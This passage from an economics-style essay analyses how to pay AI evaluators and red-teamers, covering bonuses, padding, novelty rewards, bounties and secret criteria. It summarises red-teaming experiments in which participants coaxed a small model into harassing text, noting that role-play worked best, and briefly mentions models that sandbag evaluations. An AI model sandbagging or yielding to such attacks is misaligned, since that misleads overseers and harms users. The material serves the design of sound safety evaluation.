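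None of these groups entirely stopped doing the unrewarded part of the job, so Holmström and Milgrom's extreme case describes most people's behavior poorly, and the running example fits the evidence better.

The results could also depend on how much unrewarded work people did beforehand. Kenyan teachers who were often absent did not have as much good teaching to give up as conscientious teachers would have.

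### How much of this applies to AI evaluators?

None of these studies involved AI evaluators, so how well they apply depends on which conditions the evaluators share with the workers studied. The workers in Fujian are the closest match in how hard it is to detect neglected work, though neglect by AI evaluators would be even harder to detect. Anyone who opens the box can see that an alarm's instructions are missing, but there is nothing to inspect when a tester never tries a line of attack.

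The reassuring result from Al-Ubaydli and colleagues is less likely to apply to AI evaluators, because it depends on workers believing that their employer may be able to recognise poor work. Experienced evaluators know how little a payer can tell from a clean report, so they are unlikely to take a bonus for runs as a sign that someone is checking their probing.

Skill and reputation could make evaluators behave differently from factory workers on a short-term bonus. Hong and colleagues describe an experiment by Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor on the referees of an economics journal, who are also experts judging other people's work. Referees paid to submit reports before a deadline became much faster. The quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, didn't decline, but their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

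By analogy, evaluators with a bonus for runs might keep up the work that clients and other testers can recognise as theirs, such as a clear report or a clever published attack. They would be more likely to cut back on work that nobody could credit to them, such as an afternoon spent on an idea that came to nothing, and much exploratory probing is work of this kind. The referees' small response suggests that professional pride limits the damage, although refereeing one paper takes much less time than evaluating a model.

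The Indian study supports leaving evaluators free to choose what to test, but it may overstate the value of their judgement. A regulator can return to the same plants over many years and learn which ones pollute. An AI evaluator faces new models every few months and rarely learns what it missed, so its judgement may improve slowly. The exercise with hidden sandbagging models showed that even a skilled team can misjudge badly. Evaluators who repeatedly test related models and hear about failures found after release are more likely to have expertise like the regulator's.

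People may also take time to respond to a bonus. In Kenya, the effect on scores under the prize formula grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second, after teachers had seen the first prizes awarded and understood the rules better. A brief trial with AI evaluators could therefore underestimate a bonus's eventual effect on their work. But evaluators may respond faster than most workers, because their job already involves looking for loopholes.

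The experiment in Fujian is probably the best guide to the direction of the effect among evaluators who now receive a fixed fee and are short of time or access. It is a poor guide to the size of the effect because its workers did repetitive tasks, had a day or so to earn the bonus, and had little professional reputation at stake.

A more direct test could follow the same design. Researchers could give evaluators a set of models, some with a hidden flaw, and offer a randomly chosen half of the evaluators a bonus for logged runs. The number of flaws each group found would measure the quality of its work, as the secret inspectors did in the earlier study. Recruiting enough people would be difficult because skilled evaluators are scarce and each may need days to search one model. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, measured each worker's output and defects every hour, which gave them more than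 2,000 observations from 126 people.

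## Can a better measure, or pay for findings, solve the problem?

The employers, insurers and charities in these studies rewarded only part of what they wanted. One remedy is to choose a measure closer to the payer's goal. A more radical one is to stop measuring the work and pay for each danger an evaluator finds. Both can improve on a bonus for test runs, but both give evaluators new ways to earn money without making anyone safer.

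### Noise and distortion

A noisy measure varies for reasons the worker can't control. A distorted measure rewards a different mix of activities from the one the payer values, even when it is exact. A complete log of test runs has no errors, but an evaluator who earns a bonus only from that log has no financial reason to probe.

A measure can move closely with what the payer cares about and still be a poor basis for pay. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, explains this using a company's earnings and its stock price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle, so they may be highly correlated, but a manager who is paid on earnings can still neglect the long-term work that the stock price reflects. Similarly, AI evaluators with longer access to a model might complete more runs and also find more dangers, but a bonus for runs would do nothing to encourage probing.

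### How much a distorted measure can achieve

Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie (1994) and George Baker (1992, 2002) developed the theory of the losses that distortion causes. Gibbons presents a simple version with two activities.

Let a be the list of the evaluator's efforts, here on runs and on probing, and let f be the list of what a unit of each is worth to the payer. In the running example, f is (2, 6). The work is worth f·a to the payer, where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The payer can't write f·a into a contract, so it pays a bonus α on a measure g·a, where g lists how much a unit of each activity adds to the measure. For a count of runs, g is (1, 0).

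Suppose that neither side minds risk, that the evaluator does nothing without a bonus, and that the cost of each activity is half the square of the effort on it. The evaluator increases each effort until its marginal cost equals its reward, which gives a = αg. The joint gain is then

α(f·g) − ½α²(g·g)

The best bonus rate is (f·g)/(g·g), which produces a joint gain of (f·g)²/(2g·g). If the payer could pay for value itself, the evaluator would choose a = f and the joint gain would be ½(f·f). Dividing the first gain by the second gives the share of the possible surplus that the measure can capture:

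(f·g)² / ((f·f)(g·g)) = cos²θ

If we draw f and g as arrows, θ is the angle between them. The measure captures everything the payer values when θ is zero and nothing when θ is 90 degrees. The length of g doesn't matter, because a payer that counts runs in batches of 500 can pay 500 times as much per batch as it would per run.

| What the measure credits | Best bonus rate | Runs, probing | Joint gain | Share captured |
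|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value itself | 1 | 2, 6 | 20 | 100% |
| Runs only | 2 | 2, 0 | 2 | 10% |
| Runs and probing equally | 4 | 4, 4 | 16 | 80% |
| Runs, probing and worthless padding equally | 2.67 | 2.67, 2.67 | 10.7 | 53% |

A measure can be useful without closely matching the payer's values. Crediting runs and probing equally undervalues probing by a factor of three but still captures eight times as much as counting runs alone.

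Noise reduces these shares further when the evaluator dislikes risk. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the captured share is cos²θ multiplied by

(g·g) / (g·g + rσ²)

where rσ² again combines dislike of risk with the noise in the measure. Imagine that an expert grades each evaluation, and that a unit of probing raises the grade three times as much as a unit of runs, so that g is (1, 3). The grade has no distortion. If rσ² is 10, noise halves the share to 50%, but an exact count of runs captures only 10%. The noise would have to be nine times as great before the count did equally well. Gibbons puts the general lesson as "alignment is more important than noise".

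Gibbons also notes that this cost function omits the potentially important case where the activities compete for the worker's attention. Budde extends the result to tasks that affect each other's costs. The next table applies that extension to the running example's cross terms, still assuming no baseline motivation.

| Cross term C₁₂ | Share captured by counting runs | Share captured by crediting both equally |
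|---|---|---|
| ½ (substitutes) | 11% | 59% |
| 0 (independent) | 10% | 80% |
| −½ (complements) | 48% | 92% |

When runs make probing easier, a count of runs is a much better measure than you would expect from the angle between f and g. Budde points out that a measure should be judged by whether the efforts it produces are close to the best ones.

Flat pay is no longer worthless once the evaluator has some baseline motivation. In the full running example, where runs displace probing and the evaluator would do two units of each without a bonus, flat pay captures 54% of the possible gain. A bonus for runs can only reduce this, but a bonus on a measure that credits both tasks equally would raise it to 80% if the evaluator didn't mind risk. Multitask theory therefore rules out bonuses in AI evaluation only when the measure leaves out the valuable part of the work, though a measure that includes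 it is hard to find.

### Padding and nearly free runs

A payer can't count good ideas, but it can count the hours testers spend probing or the prompts they log. Such measures give some credit for probing, but they also give credit for padding, which is work that raises the measure and is worth nothing to the payer. Gibbons recalls that Sears paid mechanics in its car-repair shops based on the profits from repairs that customers authorized. Some mechanics misled customers into authorizing repairs they didn't need, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

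An evaluator can pad a prompt log by rewording the same attack 500 times, or a timesheet by probing slowly or leaving a session open while doing something else. The length of the day limits the hours a tester can claim, but prompts and runs have no such limit, since a tester can ask an AI model to write thousands of variations on an attack and leave software to run them overnight.

The 53% in the table assumes that padding is as tiring as real work. If the marginal cost of padding rises only a tenth as fast as that of real work, the captured share falls to 13% and the best bonus rate falls from 2.67 to 0.67. If it rises a hundredth as fast, the share falls to less than 2% and the rate to 0.08. A bonus of $60 a run, as in the earlier example, might be unwise when each run takes a person half an hour, and it would make far less sense when a run costs a few cents.

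Automation also makes near-duplicates more likely, even when nobody intends to cheat. *DiveR-CT* (2024) describes automated red-teaming as more scalable and consistent than manual probing, but finds that existing systems often produce less varied attacks because they maximize the share that succeed. Once a system has an attack that works, it can reliably raise its score by producing more versions of it.

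A payer could refuse to count prompts that closely resemble earlier ones. But the payer sometimes needs repeated prompts to estimate how often a failure occurs. It should therefore use a similarity filter only when counting different attacks, and specify the number of repeats in the test plan.

Combining measures can help more. Suppose one measure counts runs and another counts runs and probing equally. A payer could pay 6 per unit of the second measure and deduct 4 per unit of the first. The evaluator would then earn 2 for a unit of runs and 6 for a unit of probing, matching what each is worth. But padding that raises only the second measure would also earn 6 per unit, as much as probing.

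Employers try to balance imperfect measures. *Performance Measure Properties* (2007) examines managers' pay at car dealerships and finds that dealerships put most weight on measures with less distortion, less risk and less room for manipulation. They also use several bonuses at once, and they decide some rewards, such as promotions and autonomy, after seeing how a manager behaved, which deters manipulation. An organization that pays AI evaluators could also decide some rewards afterward, by giving repeat contracts to evaluators whose logs contain real variety, if it has someone who can read the logs.

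### Paying red-teamers for novelty

If testers tend to repeat attacks that work, a payer could offer more for attacks that nobody has tried. *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, April 2024) proposes paying red-teamers for both the harmfulness and the novelty of what they find. Developers often ask red-teamers to assess their own success, so under the proposal separate validators would confirm each finding and judge its severity. The reward for novelty is meant to spread testers across different kinds of attack.

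The same three economists tested the idea in two preregistered experiments in April and July 2025. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) gives an early account, and Walter's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), includes a fuller analysis.

The first experiment had 521 participants and the second had 554, recruited through Prolific, an online panel. All lived in the United States and had agreed to see potentially harmful content. After answering questions that checked their understanding of the rules, they held three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model with loose safeguards, and tried to make it produce harassing text using any approach they liked. The whole task typically took about half an hour, and average pay was £6.41 an hour in the first experiment and £9.79 in the second.

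Software scored every reply immediately. OpenAI's moderation tool rated how harassing the reply was, from 0 to 1. A second program scored its novelty by converting it into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measuring its distance from the most similar reply that anyone in the same group had obtained in an earlier chat. The comparison excluded replies from the current chat, so participants could refine an attack without losing novelty.

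The control group earned money for harassment alone:

fixed pay + bonus × harassment

The treatment group also needed novelty:

fixed pay + bonus × harassment × novelty

Only the best reply from each chat counted towards the bonus. In the first experiment, novelty ran from 0 to 1, so a treated participant could never earn more than a control participant for equally harassing text. The researchers worried that lower pay might reduce effort. In the second experiment, they rescaled novelty to run from 1 to 2, so treated participants could never earn less. If the novelty reward had the same effect in both experiments, the level of pay was probably not the cause.

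The researchers judged both groups by novelty-weighted harm, which is the harassment score multiplied by the 0-to-1 novelty score. The next table gives averages for the reply in each chat that scored highest on this measure.

| | Experiment 1, harm only | Experiment 1, harm × novelty | Experiment 2, harm only | Experiment 2, harm × novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 248 | 273 | 287 | 267 |
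| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Novelty-weighted harm | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Messages per chat | 9.29 | 8.47 | 9.72 | 9.54 |

Groups paid for novelty-weighted harm produced about a fifth less of it than the other groups, because their replies were much less harassing and no more novel.

The p-values for the control groups' advantage are 0.025 and 0.037, but they come from one-sided tests, which consider only differences in that direction. Because the researchers had predicted the opposite result, the two-sided values of 0.050 and 0.074 are a fairer guide, and they make each experiment borderline by itself. The fall in harassment is clearer, with two-sided values of 0.005 and 0.016, and a result that appeared in both experiments is harder to dismiss.

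Lack of effort probably doesn't explain why treated participants did worse. The 2025 draft reported no significant difference in the number of messages. Walter later found that the control group sent about 10% more messages per chat in the first experiment (p = 0.023), but found no significant difference in the second (p = 0.627). The test treats each person's three chats as coming from different people, which probably makes the first difference look more certain than it is. In the second experiment, treated participants could earn more than the control group and sent almost as many messages, yet they still did worse.

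The novelty reward changed what people typed. Messages from the treated groups were more varied, by a small but statistically significant amount, and covered different subjects on average. But most of the new things people tried didn't work, and the model's replies showed no consistent gain in variety.

Many participants also misjudged what would work. Their most common approaches were to use hate speech, insults or calls for violence themselves, apparently expecting the model to respond in the same way. Indirect approaches, such as role-play or asking for ever larger quantities of text, worked much better, but fewer people used them. The better-performing half of participants produced nearly all the novelty-weighted harm in every group. Rehse and colleagues also point out that a tester can learn from a novelty score that an attack resembles an earlier one, but not where to look instead.

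### What a better measure could not do

These results don't fit the cos²θ formula well. In the first experiment, the researchers based the treated group's bonus on the same quantity they used to judge success, so the angle between measure and value was zero. The control group's measure left out novelty. The formula predicts that the treated group would do at least as well as the control group, but it assumes that workers know how their efforts affect the measure. Most of these participants didn't know how to get harassing text out of the model, and adding a second goal seems to have made a difficult task harder.

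Experienced evaluators might respond better, since they know more attacks and have more time to develop one. Walter cites Gary Charness and Daniela Grieco, who found that money improved creative work on tasks with a specific goal but not on open-ended ones. Finding a dangerous capability that nobody has described is closer to an open-ended task.

A minimum standard for harm might also help. Among replies that exceeded a chosen level of harassment, those from the treated groups were more novel at most of the levels Walter tested. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than the main result. The treated groups produced fewer strongly harassing replies, so this comparison may be between their best testers and a broader selection of the control group's.

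The first experiment also showed a small benefit for a payer on a tight budget. The treated group produced more novelty-weighted harm per pound of bonus than the control group, though partly because the pay formula made its bonuses smaller. This advantage disappeared in the second experiment, where the treated group's bonuses were larger.

Both groups earned bonuses for the quality of their results. Nobody received flat pay or a payment for each prompt, so the experiments can't show whether paying by the count reduces exploratory probing. They do show that a well-designed measure can fail even when nobody cheats. Walter concludes that payers should choose skilled testers, train them in effective tactics and set a minimum standard for harm before they reward novelty.

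### Bounties for confirmed findings

A bounty pays a tester for demonstrating a real weakness, and pays nothing for hours, prompts or runs. Testers therefore no longer profit from idle hours or duplicate prompts, and exploratory probing becomes worthwhile whenever it is the best way to find a weakness. Walter cites field evidence from Wang and colleagues that higher bug bounties redirect testers towards more valuable targets.

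But a bounty pays nothing for a careful search of a safe model. In the earlier example of clean reports, a diligent evaluator finds an existing danger 80% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. Suppose diligence costs an extra $20,000. If half of all models have the danger, diligence raises the chance of earning the bounty by 30 percentage points, so the bounty must be at least $67,000 to make the effort worthwhile. If one model in twenty has it, the chance rises by only 3 points, and the bounty must be at least $667,000.

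The payer spends the same on average in both cases, about $27,000 for each diligent evaluation, because it pays the larger bounty less often. But the evaluator would earn nothing from 96% of its evaluations instead of 60%. Under the risk premium formula used earlier, it would need 16 times as much compensation for risk. Few small non-profits could pay their staff on those terms. A developer could attract hundreds of amateurs instead, each risking only a few evenings, but they are unlikely to have the expertise or access that testing for biological weapons requires.

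Rehse and colleagues see an advantage in making a developer pay for each red-teaming success, because the developer then has a reason to fix its model before red-teaming starts.

How well a bounty works also depends on how it defines a finding. If every confirmed weakness earns the same amount, testers will look for the easiest ones and may split one weakness into several reports. If more serious weaknesses earn more, testers have a reason to exaggerate how serious theirs are. Separate validators can limit both problems, but they need a great deal of expert time.

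Rules that make findings easier to confirm also introduce distortions. The 50% reproducibility rule in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty saves the company from chasing flukes, but a tester earns nothing for a hijacking attack that works once in a hundred attempts, even though an attacker could simply repeat it. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* raises a related concern about a public contest in which OpenAI told entrants how to evaluate their findings and present them to a judging panel. Whoever writes those instructions has considerable power over which risks people look for.

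Bounties also seem to conflict with the principle that an evaluator's pay shouldn't depend on its verdict. People usually worry that a developer will reward favorable verdicts, whereas a bounty rewards unfavorable ones. Bounty hunters are therefore useful for attacking a model but less suited to judging whether it is safe overall.

### A red team that wants to succeed

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) deliberately use this bias in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. In their hypothetical example, a developer measures how long red-teamers take to get harmful requests past its safeguards, then estimates whether that much effort would deter an amateur attacker. The estimate is cautious only if the red-teamers try at least as hard as the attacker would.

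An appendix describes the red team's incentives. The developer pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk as much as possible. Members of the public in a bounty programme earn money only for requests they fulfil. Red-teamers shouldn't own shares in the developer or stand to gain from the model's release, since they might then prefer not to succeed.

Clymer and colleagues can pay for results because they have a fairly good measure of them. Experts write a list of harmful requests in advance, and a grader scores each answer between 0 and 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model's answer would be without safeguards. The list makes this a narrower job than looking for unknown dangers, and a red-teamer earns nothing for noticing a threat that isn't on it.

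Even this measure needs protection from gaming. Red-teamers in the example can submit answers without penalty, but only once every five minutes, so that they can't find the right one by guessing repeatedly. Clymer and colleagues say that Anthropic took the same approach in a recent bug bounty. A harsher alternative is to penalize wrong answers heavily, to reflect the time an attacker would lose by acting on bad information.

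They also suggest scoring each tester by the number of requests fulfilled in that tester's weakest category, so that the tester can raise the score only by working on that category. This is a neat way to discourage specializing in easy requests, though again it covers only categories that somebody has thought of.

Clymer and colleagues' remedy for boredom is less convincing. The developer removes contractors who perform much worse than the others, to keep the rest "on their toes". But a contractor who spends a week on an unfamiliar line of attack may well score badly that week, so the threat of removal could push everyone towards methods that already work. This might slowly reduce the red team's diversity, which Clymer and colleagues want so that the team explores many strategies.

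### Rewarding vigilance

A bounty may also stop working once it has made companies behave. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, model a market in which a government wants private auditors to invest in good methods but can't tell which ones have. A high-quality auditor catches an unsafe AI company 60% of the time and, without government money, loses 1 unit per company. A low-quality auditor catches none and breaks even.

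Companies see how good their auditor is before deciding how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only when their auditor is good.

The government could offer a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company an auditor catches. It could instead pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour, which Bova et al. call a "vigilant" incentive. The table shows what each kind of auditor earns.

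| How companies behave | Bounty, high-quality auditor | Bounty, low-quality auditor | Vigilant pay, high-quality auditor | Vigilant pay, low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only with a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row, where companies adapt, is the most important. A good auditor's presence makes them behave, so it finds nothing, earns no bounty and cannot recover its costs. A larger bounty wouldn't help, since there would still be nobody to catch. With vigilant pay, the good auditor keeps its 1.2 because nothing went wrong, while the bad one has to give the money back.

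Bova et al. also simulate 50 auditors and 50 companies that gradually copy whoever is doing best. The bounty has almost no effect on either group. Vigilant pay leads many auditors to invest in quality and reduces unsafe behaviour, though some auditors become complacent once companies are safe, when a low-quality auditor earns the most (first row of the table). The benefit is smaller when the market has only about 10 AI companies, which is closer to the number that build the most advanced models. If the payment is much larger, auditors also slow down companies whose work carries little risk.

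The argument applies best to a developer's conduct, such as whether it follows its own safety procedures, because a developer can decide to behave better when a good auditor arrives. The last row of the table doesn't describe a test for dangerous capabilities very well, since a developer can't decide in the same way whether a finished model knows how to help someone make a weapon.

For those tests, the two schemes differ little. Suppose a model has a hidden danger and an evaluator will either gain $100,000 for finding it or lose $100,000 for missing it. In both cases, the evaluator ends up $100,000 better off by finding the danger than by missing it, so it has the same financial reason to search. Vigilant pay has the advantage that an evaluator of a safe model still gets paid. But it works only if the payer eventually learns about the misses, and with AI models the payer seldom does.

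Bova et al. acknowledge that governments would need a strong capacity to monitor AI incidents, but their model assumes that every miss is discovered. If only some are, a careless auditor can often keep the money. When companies adapt, the payment multiplied by the chance of discovery must exceed the extra cost of being a good auditor. A payment of 1.2 times the extra cost is enough only if more than 83% of misses are discovered. If 10% are, the payment must be more than 10 times the extra cost. The model's auditors also never accuse a safe company, but real evaluators who could lose that much money for a miss would have a strong reason to raise false alarms.

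A payer could discover more misses by hiding flaws in some models, as in the experiment proposed earlier for testing bonuses, and paying evaluators who find them. Unlike a bounty on a safe model, this would give a careful evaluator something to find, and the payer would know immediately if the evaluator missed it. The payer would also have to penalize false reports, or evaluators could earn the bonus by reporting a flaw in every model. However, making a convincing flaw takes skill, and evaluators would learn to look for the kinds of flaw that payers know how to plant.

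## What can a payer change besides the bonus?

Better measures and bounties change what an evaluator is paid for. A payer can also change the job itself. Holmström and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by making competing tasks less attractive. Nobody can reward exploratory probing directly, so a payer has good reason to look at the tasks that compete with it.

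### Separate jobs for runs and probing

If a bonus for runs draws evaluators away from probing, the payer could hire one evaluator for the runs and another for the probing. The first could then earn a bonus without neglecting other work, and the second could receive flat pay.

Holmström and Milgrom study this idea with two identical workers who divide many small tasks between them. The payer can set a different bonus rate for each worker on each task, and the burden on each worker depends only on the total attention they give to their tasks.

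Holmström and Milgrom's Proposition 5 is that two workers should never share responsibility for a task. Anyone who earns a bonus on a task bears the risk from noise in its measure, however little of the work they do, so when two workers share a task, the payer pays two risk premiums for the same noise. The proof divides the shared tasks between the workers so that each task gets the same total attention as before and each worker does the same total work. The payer can then cancel each worker's bonuses on the tasks they gave up, which reduces risk without changing anything else.

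Under Proposition 6, a payer dividing tasks between two workers should give the easily measured ones to the person who works more in total and the rest to the other. The person who works more needs a higher bonus rate, because each extra hour is more tiring. The rate also has to be equally attractive on all of that person's tasks, or they would drop the worst-paid ones. Such high rates are expensive when the measure is noisy.

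For example, suppose r is 1, two workers have bonus rates of 1 and 2, and the noise in two equally long tasks has variances of 1 and 10. If the worker with the lower rate does the noisier task, the risk premiums are 5 and 2, or 7 in total. If the workers swap tasks, the total is 20.5.

Under Proposition 7, the payer should also treat the two workers differently, even if they start out identical. One should do less strenuous work that is hard to measure, with weaker incentives. Probing has no usable measure, so the worker who specializes in it should get flat pay.

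In the running example, however, separate jobs do worse than mixed ones.

| Two evaluators | Total runs | Total probing | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both do both tasks, on flat pay | 4 | 4 | 44 |
| One does only runs, with a bonus rate of 1; the other only probes, on flat pay | 4 | 3 | 34 |
| Both only probe, on flat pay | 0 | 6 | 45 |

The specialists complete as many runs as the generalists but do one unit less probing, so the payer loses 6. They also enjoy their work less, which is a further loss of 3.5, and the bonus carries a risk premium of 0.5. Under the example's cost function, varied work is easier, because an evaluator who is tired of runs still finds the first hours of probing fairly easy.

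Two evaluators who only probe come out slightly ahead, but only because the example gives the first few hundred runs no extra value.

Separate jobs look better as the two tasks become closer substitutes. At a cross term of 1, the evaluator's cost depends only on total attention, as Holmström and Milgrom assume. If we adjust the baseline terms so that each generalist still does two units of each task, the specialists overtake the generalists at a cross term of about 0.96. At 1, where the assumption holds exactly, they lead by 49 to 48, so a payer that needs both kinds of work gains only 2% from separating the jobs.

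The loss from separation is much larger when runs and probing help each other. With a cross term of −½, two generalists produce a joint gain of 36 on flat pay and 55 with the best bonus, while the specialists produce 10. For example, Anthropic's researchers used routine transcripts to decide where to look for sandbagging, and the UK AI Security Institute's red-teamers automated an attack they had found by hand. Specialists can share transcripts too, but a prober who sees only a summary of 10,000 runs may miss a strange reply that would have suggested a new attack. If the specialists work for different organisations, confidentiality terms may prevent them from sharing anything.

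Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that some work can't be divided. A factory can't hire one person to make an object quickly and another to make it well. Test runs have the same problem, since someone has to check that the successes are genuine. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell by more than half after reviewers checked them. A specialist who earns a bonus for runs would have reason to skip the checking, so the payer should assign it to someone who earns nothing from the count.

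### Requiring a minimum

Requiring a minimum number of runs has an effect only if the minimum is more than the evaluator would have done anyway. In the running example, an evaluator on flat pay does two units of runs, so a requirement of two or fewer changes nothing. The next table shows the effect of higher requirements and compares it with the earlier case in which the tasks are complements.

| Units of runs required | Probing, substitutes | Joint gain, substitutes | Probing, complements | Joint gain, complements |
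|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 2 | 22 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 20.6 | 2.5 | 22.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 18.5 | 3 | 26.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 32 |

When the tasks are substitutes, requiring four units halves the probing, as does a bonus rate of 1.5. The requirement still yields a little more than the bonus's joint gain of only 17.4, because a fixed requirement doesn't expose the evaluator to risk. This advantage shrinks if bad luck, such as a broken connection to the model, could leave the evaluator short of the minimum. The evaluator would then do extra runs early as a precaution, unless the contract excused such delays.

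Minimums are most useful with evaluators who have little interest in the work. If an evaluator has no baseline motivation, the best bonus produces a joint gain of only 1. If the contract instead requires two units of runs, the benefit is 4 and the cost is 2, so the joint gain is 2. A minimum set slightly below what a keen evaluator would do anyway therefore protects the payer against a lazy evaluator and loses nothing with a keen one.

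A payer can easily set the level too high, especially if it adds requirements one at a time. Each new test suite may look modest, but together they can use up the days left for probing.

A payer can also cap the number of runs. In the running example, a cap of about 330 raises the joint gain from 22 to 22.7. A more practical version would reserve part of the query allowance and a few days of the schedule for unscripted work. The payer could check that nobody used this time for scripted tests, but still couldn't tell whether the unscripted work was any good.

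Minimums can also apply to the developer. The EU Code requires developers to give evaluators at least 20 business days, so runs and probing compete less for the evaluators' time.

### Staff, contractors and the test library

Evaluators build up libraries of test suites, harnesses and records of attacks that worked. A contractor who owns their library has a reason to spend time improving it instead of running a client's tests, while an employee's library belongs to the employer. Holmström and Milgrom's Proposition 2 covers cases where testing and improving the library are both important, and nobody can measure the library's value well enough to base a contract on it. In those cases, an employee should get a fixed wage and a contractor should get a bonus for output.

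Suppose an evaluator spends t₁ units of effort on a client's tests, which produces value of 8t₁ − t₁², and t₂ units on the library, which adds 8t₂ − t₂². Its disutility from effort is ½(t₁ + t₂ − 4)², so it willingly supplies 4 units in total on flat pay.

On flat pay, an employee will split the 4 units evenly if asked, for a joint gain of 24, while a contractor will spend all 4 on its own library, for a joint gain of at most 16. With the same noise in the count as before (rσ² = 1), the best bonus rate for the contractor is about 1.7, which raises the joint gain to 26.3. That figure leaves out the uncertainty about the library's value, a risk the contractor bears and needs to be compensated for. If the library might become worthless when the next model comes out, employment could easily be the better arrangement.

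Holmström and Milgrom find some support for this theory in Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein's studies of the electronics industry. Companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent representatives when they found it hard to measure each person's sales. Fast-food chains show a similar contrast in pay. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus.

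For AI evaluation, the theory favours salaried staff at a public institute that owns its tests. It also suggests flat pay for contractors who, like the EU AI Office's, build tools that the client will keep. Anthropic has begun to give METR employee-like access, but such access doesn't make an evaluator an employee in this sense, which depends on who owns the tools.

A developer is in a more awkward position because its own evaluators work for a company that wants to release the model, and if it hires outsiders but owns their library, it can see the questions and train on them. An outside evaluator should therefore usually keep ownership of its library, and the developer has to accept that the evaluator will sometimes prioritize improving the library over running the developer's tests.

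### May evaluators sell other services?

An evaluator may also advise other companies, publish research or test a rival's model. Holmström and Milgrom assume that a payer can forbid an outside activity but can't limit how much time the worker spends on it. Every hour spent on the activity is one less for the payer's work.

Suppose t days of consulting earn the evaluator 8t − t², and a day of evaluation is worth 5 to the payer. On flat pay, the evaluator consults for 4 days, since more consulting would not raise its earnings. It earns 16 from consulting and the payer loses evaluation worth 20, so both would be better off with a ban on consulting and a larger fixed fee. With a bonus of 4 per day of evaluation, the evaluator would stop consulting after 2 days. It would earn 12 from consulting and the payer would lose evaluation worth 10, so the payer should allow consulting.

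More generally, their Proposition 3 shows that the more a worker earns from good performance, the more freedom the payer should allow. It also shows that a payer may be right to forbid one activity and permit a less valuable one, if the first is more likely to take up too much time. Under Proposition 4, when performance is hard to measure, the payer should offer a smaller bonus and impose more restrictions. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that this is why bureaucracies have so many rigid rules.

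By this reasoning, evaluators on flat pay should face stricter limits on outside work than evaluators on a bonus. But an evaluator allowed to serve only one client depends on that client for its income, which gives it a strong reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Testing several developers' models also teaches evaluators what to look for. A sensible compromise would be to require the named testers to work on nothing else during the few weeks of access, but let their organisation serve other clients. Separately, banning the organisation from selling advice to the developer whose model it is testing would protect its independence.

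### Keeping the criteria secret

Teachers keep exam questions secret so that students will learn the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham made this argument about civil service exams in 1830. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when the argument applies to pay.

In one model, a worker finds one of two tasks easier, but the employer doesn't know which. The employer needs both done and can measure both, but can't split the job between two people. If it pays equally for each, the worker does only the easier one. The employer can't correct this by paying more for the harder task, because it doesn't know which task that is. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't solve the problem either, because workers are tempted to choose the one that pays more for the task they prefer.

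The employer could instead toss a coin, after the work is done, to decide which task to reward. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of both. If only the chosen task earns anything, the gap between the two efforts is

(ln λ)/(rβ)

where λ is how many times more costly the harder task is, r is the worker's dislike of risk and β is the bonus rate on the chosen task. If the harder task costs 20% more, r is 2 and β is 1, the worker divides their effort 61 to 39. If r is 4, the split is 55 to 45.

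Workers dislike the uncertainty, so the employer has to pay them more to accept it. Ederer and colleagues find that secrecy is most likely to be worthwhile when the worker only slightly prefers one task and strongly dislikes risk, when the employer badly needs both tasks done, and when the measures are accurate. If the employer knows which task the worker prefers, it can always do at least as well with a published contract.

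The main obstacle to using the coin toss in AI evaluation is that it requires a measure of both tasks, and a payer may be able to measure only the runs. But it might be able to pay an expert to examine a small part of the probing closely, and keep secret which part. Ederer and colleagues show that rewarding a few randomly chosen tasks can save on monitoring while still encouraging balanced effort.

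Whether the payer should announce which areas will be checked depends on the evaluator. Suppose an expert can examine two of ten risk areas, and the payer withholds $50,000 for each of the two that the evaluator has neglected. If the payer keeps the choice secret, neglecting an area costs the evaluator $10,000 on average. An evaluator that can cover an area properly for $8,000 will then cover all ten. One that needs $12,000 per area will cover none, unless it dislikes risk enough to cover them anyway, but it would have covered the two chosen areas if the payer had announced them. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, similarly concludes that students who find learning hard need to know exactly what an exam requires, because an incentive spread over the whole syllabus may be too weak to make them study at all.

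Secrets also leak. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, study a different relationship, in which an evaluator hides its test questions from a developer so that the developer will improve its model broadly. Each round of testing reveals some of the tasks. They calculate an upper limit on the resulting loss, which grows in proportion to

kt/(kt + N)

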